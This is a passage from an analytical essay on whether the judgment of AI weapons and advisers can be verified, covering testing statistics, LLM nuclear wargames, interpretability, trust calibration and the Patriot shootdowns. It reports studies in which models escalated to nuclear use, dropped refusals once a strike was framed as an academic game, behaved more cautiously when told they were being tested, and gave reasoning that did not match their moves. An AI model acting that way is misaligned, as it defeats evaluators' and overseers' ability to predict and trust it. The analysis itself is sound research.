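If each trial is an hour of flight, the last row is close to what regulators expect of the software that flies an airliner. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can establish such rates by testing. They also rejected the obvious workaround of having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. The versions may share mistakes, and showing that they fail independently would take about as much testing as the developer had hoped to avoid.

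Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by asking what a clean record implies about the future. A general form of Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next m trials all succeed after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. An observer who has seen 30,000 clean trials and has no other information should therefore give only even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean.

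Few people would demand an airliner's reliability from a weapon, and 30,000 trials are within reach for a developer who can run them on a computer. But the trials have to be independent. Suppose the developer has 30,000 video frames, 1,000 from each of 30 test flights. Frames from the same flight show the same weather and much the same vehicles, so a program that gets one of them right will probably get the next one right too. If m is the number of frames per flight and ρ the correlation between frames from the same flight, the frames are worth roughly

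n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. With ρ at only 0.1, that comes to about 300, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000.

### Trials and battlefields

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the cases in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose a program really does fail only once in 10,000 cases under the conditions of the test. In war, 1% of its engagements take place in conditions the testers never tried, such as thick smoke over snow, and there it fails once in 20. Its overall failure rate is then

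0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006,

six times the tested rate. In 100,000 engagements, that means 60 wrongful ones instead of 10. More trials under the old conditions would not reveal the problem. A simulator has the same weakness, because it produces only the kinds of smoke and snow that its programmers thought to include.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that even a strong reliability framework cannot fully guarantee how these weapons will perform in operations, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and the weapons encounter situations nobody expected. The review also calls AI "brittle," meaning that a system can do well at the task it was designed for but badly at a slightly different one. Recognition software has improved since those studies appeared, which may make unfamiliar cases rarer,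 but testers would still need to know how rare they are in a particular war.

An enemy makes this worse because he can choose the conditions, while a failure rate describes what happens when cases arrive more or less at random. If one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a program mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the program may look excellent in testing. But an enemy who wants to discredit the army using it needs to find that pattern only once, and can then paint it on every ambulance in a city. He may even be able to experiment on a captured system. The targeting module from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so anyone who recovered a working one could test ways to fool it as often as he liked.

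Armies can have some of their own people play the enemy and look for such tricks before the weapon enters service. This is probably the most useful kind of test for a weapon, since each trick they find gives the engineers something to fix. Finding none is harder to interpret, because an enemy may have cleverer people and several years to look.

Testers also need to know the right answer in each trial. This is easy if the question is whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus. But the law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and reasonable officers can disagree about what is excessive. Cools and Maathuis found no practical method for getting software to imitate this judgment. If two legal advisers disagree about only 1 case in 50, then 600 of the 30,000 trials have no agreed answer, and a tester cannot tell whether the program was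 wrong in three of them or in 300. Dropping the disputed cases would remove the ones that call for judgment from the test.

### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the recent research on machine judgment concerns large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which can then answer questions or play a role. Researchers can test these models on decisions much more open than telling a tank from a bus, because the models can respond to situations that nobody described to them beforehand. They don't steer drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but governments are starting to use them to help plan military options. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have, however, promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

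In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the more aggressive move usually gained territory.

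In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model picked any of the eight moves that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest move any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all moves.

The models behaved very differently when a game had a deadline, and this is the most useful result for anyone trying to verify judgment. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them. On Payne's escalation scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war, its median peak rose from 175 to 900. A tester who ran only games without a deadline would have called it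 the most cautious of the three models. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticizes how Payne's study handled accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and produced two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. Payne reports this, but also cites GPT-5.2 as a model that "proved willing" to choose all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

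Payne contrasts this with Claude, which never reached all-out war and which he thinks had learned to stop short of it. Claude's record is weak evidence of that, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, because it covers only 14 games, counting both sides of its game against itself. A player who started an all-out war in one game out of five would still have about a 4% chance of starting none in 14 games. The record rules out only rates above about 19%, and only if the games were independent and typical of the situations one wants to predict.

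The rules may also have encouraged aggression. The more extreme move tended to win territory, so escalating made sense for a model that treated the task as a game. Such a model's moves may not show how it would advise a real president.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a very different format and got very different numbers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers cast real countries as the state that had to decide. Eight models chose from a fixed list of options and answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

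Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted whole games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one attack in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

The rest presumably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and models. The rate at which language models use nuclear weapons depends on the situation, so neither number holds in general.

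Jensen and colleagues also tested whether the models gave the same answer when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10% when advising the United States. This could be good judgment, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, or prejudice from the training data. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, because experts disagree about these scenarios, and they had not asked human experts to answer them. Consistency doesn't settle whether a model's judgment is good either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

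Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a contest over an invented resource and changed only the language of the prompt. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the researcher presented it as a move in an academic game. A developer who tested only the direct question could have mistaken those refusals for restraint.

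Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from this sensitivity. They partly repeated an earlier wargame in which all five models escalated, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Making a model's word choices less random cut its average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to write down ways to reduce tension before acting cut the score by 57%. They argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are therefore premature.

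The experiments used one small model and ran each version of the game only ten times, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the main point is fair: testing a badly configured model doesn't show what a careful user could do with it. For the same reason, a good test result is not a permanent property of the model. If fifty words of instructions can more than halve a model's escalation, the result applies only to the model with those instructions, and an officer who rewrites them under pressure is using an untested system.

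Researchers who run these simulations often do not claim to predict anything. One who studies American nuclear strategy writes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the goal is exploration. Payne also values simulations for trying out theories of crisis, and thinks researchers must first establish where the models do and don't reason like people. Simulations can still be evidence against a claim about a system. The games with deadlines, though artificial, count against the claim that GPT-5.2 would show restraint in all circumstances. Good conduct in an artificial game is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently in a real situation. Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them. In an experiment reported in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when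 one added sentence told them that they were being tested.

### What a proof can cover

Since testers can never try every case, many people hope to learn more by looking inside the system. The most ambitious way is a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program has some property for every input in a given range. A very small example shows how this works. Suppose a program computes a score of 0.6a − 0.4b from two sensor readings and fires only if the score is below zero. If a always lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is

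0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The program will therefore never fire on readings within those ranges. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs without any trials, and an enemy who can only change the readings within those ranges cannot make the program fire.

For a learned system, the engineer has to carry such ranges through every layer of a network with millions of parameters, and exact calculations soon become impractically slow. Faster methods approximate the ranges, but these tend to widen with each layer until they include both firing and not firing, and so prove nothing. Engineers have had more success with small networks and with narrow properties, such as showing that slight changes in the brightness of one picture will not change how the program classifies it.

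Faster computers and better methods will help with size, but someone still has to state in mathematical terms what the system must do. An engineer can define a slight change in brightness, but nobody can define a surrendering soldier in terms of pixels, which is largely why a network is trained to recognize one. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to translate rules of engagement and the laws of war into software have mostly failed because of their complexity. Proofs are therefore most useful for simple parts of a weapon, such as a check that blocks firing outside a set of coordinates. Even that proof assumes that the position reading is correct, and an enemy can make that reading wrong by jamming or imitating satellite signals.

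### Reading the inside of a network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. They might run a targeting program on thousands of pictures, some with civilians and some without, and record the numbers in one of its layers for each picture. They then train a much simpler program, called a probe, to tell from those numbers alone whether the picture included civilians. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information. To find out whether the targeting program uses it, they alter the numbers the probe relied on and check whether the targeting program's decision changes.

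Knowing what a system's decisions depend on could be very valuable. Suppose a program has learned to recognize enemy trucks partly by the mud around them, because most of its training pictures came from one wet spring. It might pass every test that uses pictures from the same spring. A researcher who found that its decisions depended on the mud would know to test it on farm vehicles in mud, and could predict a failure before anyone had seen one.

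Current interpretability methods recover only part of what a large network computes. A researcher who finds a pattern that seems to respond to civilians may have found one that responds to bright clothing, and must run further tests to tell the two apart. As with any tests, the results may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Failing to find a dangerous pattern also does not show that there is none. A probe that is right 99% of the time errs once in 100 uses, 100 times as often as the 1-in-10,000 wrongful engagements that a developer would need to rule out.

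DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted explainable AI to answer users' questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?", according to a list reproduced by King's College London. A method might do well on one of these and badly on the other. An investigator after a wrongful attack wants to know which part of the picture triggered it, and a map of the pixels that mattered most may be enough. Someone deciding whether to hand over the weapon needs to know about failures that haven't happened yet, and a good account of past decisions is only indirect evidence about those.

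### Can one believe a model's reasons?

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words, and the three models in Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of it. He designed the games so that this reasoning might be more than an excuse made up afterward. Each model had to write an assessment, then a forecast, and then its move, and at each step his program gave it the earlier text to read.

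Payne gives some evidence that the models' reasoning influenced their moves. Claude described a limit short of all-out war and kept to it, and the model that forecast its opponents best in games without a deadline also won the most of those games. Other evidence counts against this. GPT-5.2 often explained correctly that its position was getting worse, but kept choosing the restraint that was worsening it. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and, in the same turn, escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

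A model can reason correctly before a decision without that reasoning causing the decision. It might have a strong tendency to choose restraint from its training and write an intelligent analysis that has no effect on the choice. Chupilkin cites earlier work in which models explained their answers without mentioning the cues that had affected them. People do this too, as when a loan officer turns down a man because he is badly dressed and sincerely gives a financial reason. A bank would be unwise to verify a loan officer's judgment by reading his explanations, and an army has no better reason to verify a model's judgment that way.

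A tester can check stated reasons by changing the facts they mention. If a model's stated reason for holding fire is that children are present, the tester can remove the children from the scenario and change nothing else. If the model still holds fire, the children were probably not the deciding factor, though a second, unstated reason might have been enough on its own. With enough such comparisons, the tester learns which facts drive the decisions, and uses the written reasons mainly to choose what to vary. This method is slow and works only for facts that someone thinks to change.

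A model's stated reasoning is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If a model writes that it intends to mislead its operator, the operator should stop it and investigate, even if he is unsure how well its words match its decisions. Considerate reasoning about civilians is much weaker evidence of good judgment, because the training text contains plenty of it and a model can produce it whatever it goes on to do.

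### Justified belief without transparency

Some philosophers argue that a person can be justified in believing a system's results without seeing inside it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this position for computer simulations, which scientists use even though nobody can follow all the steps. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. They divide opacity into two problems. The person may be unable to access every step, or may have every step but be unable to check them all in a human lifetime.

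The second problem is serious even for ordinary programs. A program with 100 two-way branches has up to 2^100 possible paths. A computer checking a billion paths per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. If justified belief required someone to check every step, people would have to give up most of what they have learned from computers.

Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone can follow that process. They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches the world, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who build and use it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends this view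 to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that justification comes from access to an algorithm's inner workings.

Reliabilism fits how people treat much of what they depend on. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they had good evidence that it was effective. Reliabilism also agrees with the parity argument that opacity by itself is no reason to reject a machine. Most civilians near a target would probably side with the reliabilists and prefer an opaque system that rarely fails to an inspectable one that often does.

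The philosopher Julian Newman thinks engineers give up on transparency too easily. He argues that well-designed software is not opaque, because its makers divide it into parts that people can understand and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides detail on purpose, so that a programmer working on one part can ignore what happens in another. Newman's proposal is also hard to apply to learned systems, because training doesn't sort the parameters into parts that a person could check separately. An army could still follow his advice by using ordinary software wherever it can and training a network only for the tasks that need one.

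Applying reliabilism to weapons requires some changes. *Beyond transparency* calls an algorithm reliable if its results are true "most of the time." This may be enough for a scientist who can check a surprising result before publishing it, but a targeting program that was right 99% of the time would make 1,000 wrongful attacks in 100,000. The standard has to depend on the stakes, as it does in Coleman's inequality, so the four sources have to provide much more evidence than in most of science. The rule of three limits how much a history of success can show, and that history may stop applying when developers replace the system.

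The view also concerns results that are true or false, such as "That vehicle is a tank," and a program can have a measurable record of getting these right. "Attack now" is a decision, and a process for making decisions can be called reliable only if there is a standard for good ones. Testers can use a standard that experts agree on. Experts do not agree on one in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, so nobody could say whether a model that always gave the same answer was reliable or merely consistent.

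A well-known objection to all theories of this kind, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that any process belongs to many types at once. The same program may be very reliable at identifying vehicles in daylight, less reliable in fog, and hopeless against an enemy who has studied it. Scientists can often avoid this problem in a laboratory by keeping the conditions the same, but a commander cannot. A statement that a system is reliable therefore helps him only if it specifies the conditions and he can tell whether today's are among them.

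Transparency, where people can get it, helps most when conditions change. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can work out what would happen under a truck heavier than any that has crossed it, while someone who knows only that the bridge has never fallen has to guess. For a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, a long record in similar conditions may be enough. When an army wants to send a system into a city where the system has never operated, the record covers much less of what matters, so partial explanations of how the system works are worth having even though none could verify its judgment.

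## Do people trust armed systems to the right degree?

Good evidence about a weapon helps little if its operators trust it more or less than the evidence warrants. In a 2004 review of research on automation, John Lee and Katrina See called trust "calibrated" when it matches what a system can do. An operator with calibrated trust acts readily on warnings that are right 99% of the time and checks those that are right 60% of the time.

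In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two ways people misjudge how much to rely on automation. They used "misuse" for relying on it too much and "disuse" for neglecting it when it would have helped. It is misuse if an officer shoots down an airliner because a computer labels it a fighter, and disuse if he dismisses the computer's correct warning and loses his ship.

How much people rely on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. A tired operator with forty objects on his screen may accept a computer's advice despite his doubts because he has no time to check it. He may also trust the same computer the right amount for one task and too much or too little for another.

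### How trust changes with experience

An operator can treat his opinion of a system as if it came from a record of a successes and b failures, which puts the system's reliability at a/(a + b). After he sees s more successes and f more failures, his estimate should be

(a + s)/(a + b + s + f).

Laplace's rule is the case in which a and b are both 1. Suppose an operator starts with 9 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure, which gives an estimate of 90%. Two failures in a row should lower his estimate to 9/12, or 75%. If he had started with 99 successes and 1 failure, the same two failures should lower it only from 99% to about 97%. An operator who still gives old successes full weight after a software update or a move to another country will be slow to notice if the system has become worse.

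*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how closely people follow this kind of formula. The study gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers wrote its answers in advance to fix its accuracy in each task. People adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. At that rate, the operator who started at 90% would still put the system's reliability at 82.5% after two failures, instead of 75%.

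They also carried their opinions from one task to the next. When someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next tended to be 3 to 4 points higher, although the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task. People's beliefs about its accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its answers. None of these tasks was dangerous, and soldiers who train on one system for months may learn faster. But if the result also holds for soldiers, one whose AI assistant writes good reports may trust it too much when it starts suggesting targets.

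Some older experiments found instead that people trusted algorithms too little. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. They also lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a person who did. These findings are compatible with slow updating, because someone who forgives machines less than people may stop using a machine after lowering their estimate of it only slightly.

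### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defense system. According to MIT Technology Review, its computer sorts the objects on its radar into types, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles, and displays them as icons on a screen. The system also sends out a coded signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

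Early on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot missile crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight toward them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen.

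The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

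The crew therefore had almost no other information to check the symbol on the screen against. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But a crew that thinks a missile is a minute away has a strong reason not to wait, and Patriot instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

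The Army knew that Patriot's computer could misclassify objects. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this had happened in a series of tests, but crew training never covered the results. Patriot units also left the 1991 Gulf War convinced that the system worked. Crews could hardly have calibrated their trust when the Army had told them about the system's successes but not its failures.

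After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. As John Hawley tells it, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

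Horowitz and colleagues attribute both shootdowns to operators who had the final decision and trusted wrong signals. That describes the Tornado case well. But if John Hawley is right about the F/A-18, nobody made a final decision to fire, because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

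The Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts sorties or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But US crews fired at only 11 targets in the war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator who sees a missile symbol needs the second figure, because he has to know how likely the object is to be a missile. That figure was high because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, the same kind of imbalance that affects the screening of recruits.

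How much crews should trust a symbol also depends on its type. Of the ten objects that US crews attacked as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The only object they attacked as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, and they leave out any false symbols that crews ignored, but they suggest that crews had much better grounds for trusting the ballistic missile symbol than the anti-radiation missile symbol.

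The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on IFF, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and partly on weak links between air defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone." It concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The full report is classified, but John Hawley quoted a passage calling for training exercises with "unbriefed surprises."

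The Air Force's immediate response went to the other extreme, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in John Hawley's view the order took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot would have needed to shoot down, so no one died because of this under-reliance. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But Hawley found that training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred when crews tested new software.

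### Experiments on advice from machines

The shootdowns had too many causes for us to tell how much excessive trust contributed, but experiments can isolate its effect. In flight simulations from the 1990s, which Horowitz and colleagues summarize, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid showed what psychologists call automation bias. They missed problems that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training.

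Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could get advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and leveled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it than no introduction would.

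In the same year, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments on simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images labeled as enemies or civilians. They then said from memory which one an unlabeled image showed, and whether to attack. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

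A calculation with invented numbers shows why giving way to random advice is so harmful. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, the robot disagrees with half of their answers, and they give in to 60% of its objections, whether or not they were right. They then change 30% of their answers, so their accuracy becomes

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Someone who knows he is partly guessing may reasonably expect a machine to do better, so deferring was not necessarily foolish. Participants also knew that nobody would die. But an operator with a blurred image and a few seconds to decide is also unsure, and he may have no better way to judge the advice. Biswas and colleagues have since found that people update slowly, which suggests that he might keep deferring for some time even if he learned of the machine's mistakes.

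### What the public supports

In early 2026 Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
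|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

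In all nine countries, people rated lethal uses lower than nonlethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the fully autonomous weapon got the lowest rating in every country. Even so, its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. In the four countries shown, between about a quarter and a third of people did not rate the fully autonomous weapon.

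People in these four countries also agreed strongly, with averages above 6 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They may have judged the autonomous weapon less harshly because the question described it as a defense system that "detects and destroys enemy units," so they were rating a weapon that hits the right targets. They might have answered differently if the question had mentioned the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, such as a Tornado coming in to land.

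Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. Jungherr and colleagues measured this belief with questions such as whether AI will expand the economy and help political parties communicate with voters. People who scored one point higher on these questions were about 0.45 points more supportive across the six uses. People who were more worried about AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected other countries to use it. These are correlations, so they do not show what causes support.

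Public support affects what a government can do politically, but it is not evidence that a weapon deserves trust. Someone can be right that AI will help the economy without knowing whether a particular system can tell a jet from a missile.

### When a supervisor makes a difference

Governments often present a human supervisor as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes a supervisor who must approve every attack from one who watches and can intervene. If a weapon attacks every 10 seconds and the person watching needs a minute to notice a fault and stop it, the weapon may make six wrongful attacks first. Requiring his approval for each attack can prevent all six, but only if he refuses to give it.

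He also has to pick the right attacks to refuse. Suppose a system gives 1,100 missile alarms and 200 are false, the same share as in the Patriot's 11 engagements.

| Supervisor | False alarms stopped | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 200 | 0 of 900 |
| Refuses 10% at random | 20 of 200 | 90 of 900 |
| Refuses half of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones | 100 of 200 | 18 of 900 |

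Let q be the share of alarms that are false, c the share of false alarms that the supervisor stops, and v the share of real threats that he wrongly lets through. If L is the harm from a wrongful engagement and M the harm from a missed threat, he does more good than harm when

qcL > (1 − q)vM.

If a supervisor refuses at random, c equals v, so he helps only if qL > (1 − q)M. In that case, switching the weapon off would be better still. A supervisor who cannot tell false alarms from real ones therefore never improves on the better of two policies, approving everything or refusing everything.

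To tell them apart, he needs information the machine lacks or has misread. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado if they had known more about what else was flying. He also needs time to use the information, and superiors who will not punish him for a reasonable refusal.

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a supervisor who disagreed with a system when it was wrong. He was the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed, and the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and reported a malfunction. He was right, but an officer dismissing a real attack would have looked the same at that moment, so his success is weak evidence that officers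 can reliably recognize false alarms. Unlike Petrov, whose job was to report to his superiors, the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at a missile they thought was coming for them.

Supervision gets harder as machines get better. If only 1 alarm in 10,000 is false, an operator who sees 1,000 alarms has about a 90% chance of never seeing a false one. His experience gives him every reason to agree with the machine, and he would nearly always be right to do so. He also has to stay alert while nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked John Hawley to investigate the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable.

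Hawley still favors a high level of automation against large missile attacks, where operators who interfere too much could let missiles through. For other situations, he wants crews to practice on difficult cases until they learn when the system is likely to be wrong. Exercises with planted false alarms would help, though crews who saw too many might start to doubt real alarms. These exercises would also let an army estimate c and v for its own crews. Without these estimates, it cannot know how much safety the supervisor adds. Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

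## Can limits on use stand in for verified judgment?

An army can justify handing over a weapon under Coleman's inequality either by gathering better evidence about the agent or by restricting what it can do. Restrictions lower L, the loss if the agent fails, without raising p, the chance that it proves trustworthy.

The best available evidence showed only that the drone's p lies between 0.95 and 0.9999, which was too uncertain to justify arming it when the harm from a mistake would be 999 times the gain. If the army fits a smaller warhead and sends the drone only over a stretch of empty coast, so that the harm is 9 times the gain, even the most pessimistic estimate of p clears the new threshold of 0.9. The army can then justify a narrow grant of authority but still not a broad one, although the software is the same in both cases. These limits also cut the number of clean trials the developer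 needs from about 3,000 to about 30.

Limits usually reduce the gain too. If p is at least 0.95, the inequality holds as long as L is less than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gain. With L at 9 times the original gain, the army can give up a little over half of that gain before the inequality fails at p = 0.95. If the empty coast has nothing worth attacking, limiting the drone to that coast removes all of the gain along with the danger.

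### The limits one by one

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, groups the possible limits into controls on the weapon, on where armies use it, and on how people supervise it. The ICRC (2026) wants governments to write most of these limits into a treaty. Its legal reason is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody can do this for an unrestricted weapon, because it could strike in too many circumstances.

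An army can limit the type of weapon it hands over. A warhead that can destroy one vehicle does less harm in the wrong place than one that can bring down a building. This limit is physical, so it holds however badly the software performs. An army can also refuse certain kinds of software, such as programs that keep learning after testing.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because their status rarely changes between launch and strike. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it. A munition set to attack trucks of that shape may hit one full of fleeing civilians.

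A limit on targets is weaker than it looks when the weapon's own recognition software has to enforce it. An instruction to attack only tanks works only if the software can distinguish a tank from a bus, which may be the judgment nobody has verified. A limit enforced by a simple measurement is more dependable. For example, a gun whose circuits let it fire only at objects moving faster than the speed of sound will not attack a bus.

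**Area and duration.** These two limits multiply each other. Suppose that in each square kilometer, a vehicle that the program would mistake for a target turns up at random about once every 100 hours. A weapon that searches A square kilometers for t hours can expect to meet At/100 such vehicles, and its chance of meeting at least one is

1 − e^(−At/100).

When the program operates over one square kilometer for one hour, the chance of at least one dangerous encounter is about 1%. If the same program operates over ten square kilometers for ten hours, the chance rises to about 63%. Halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number of dangerous encounters to a quarter.

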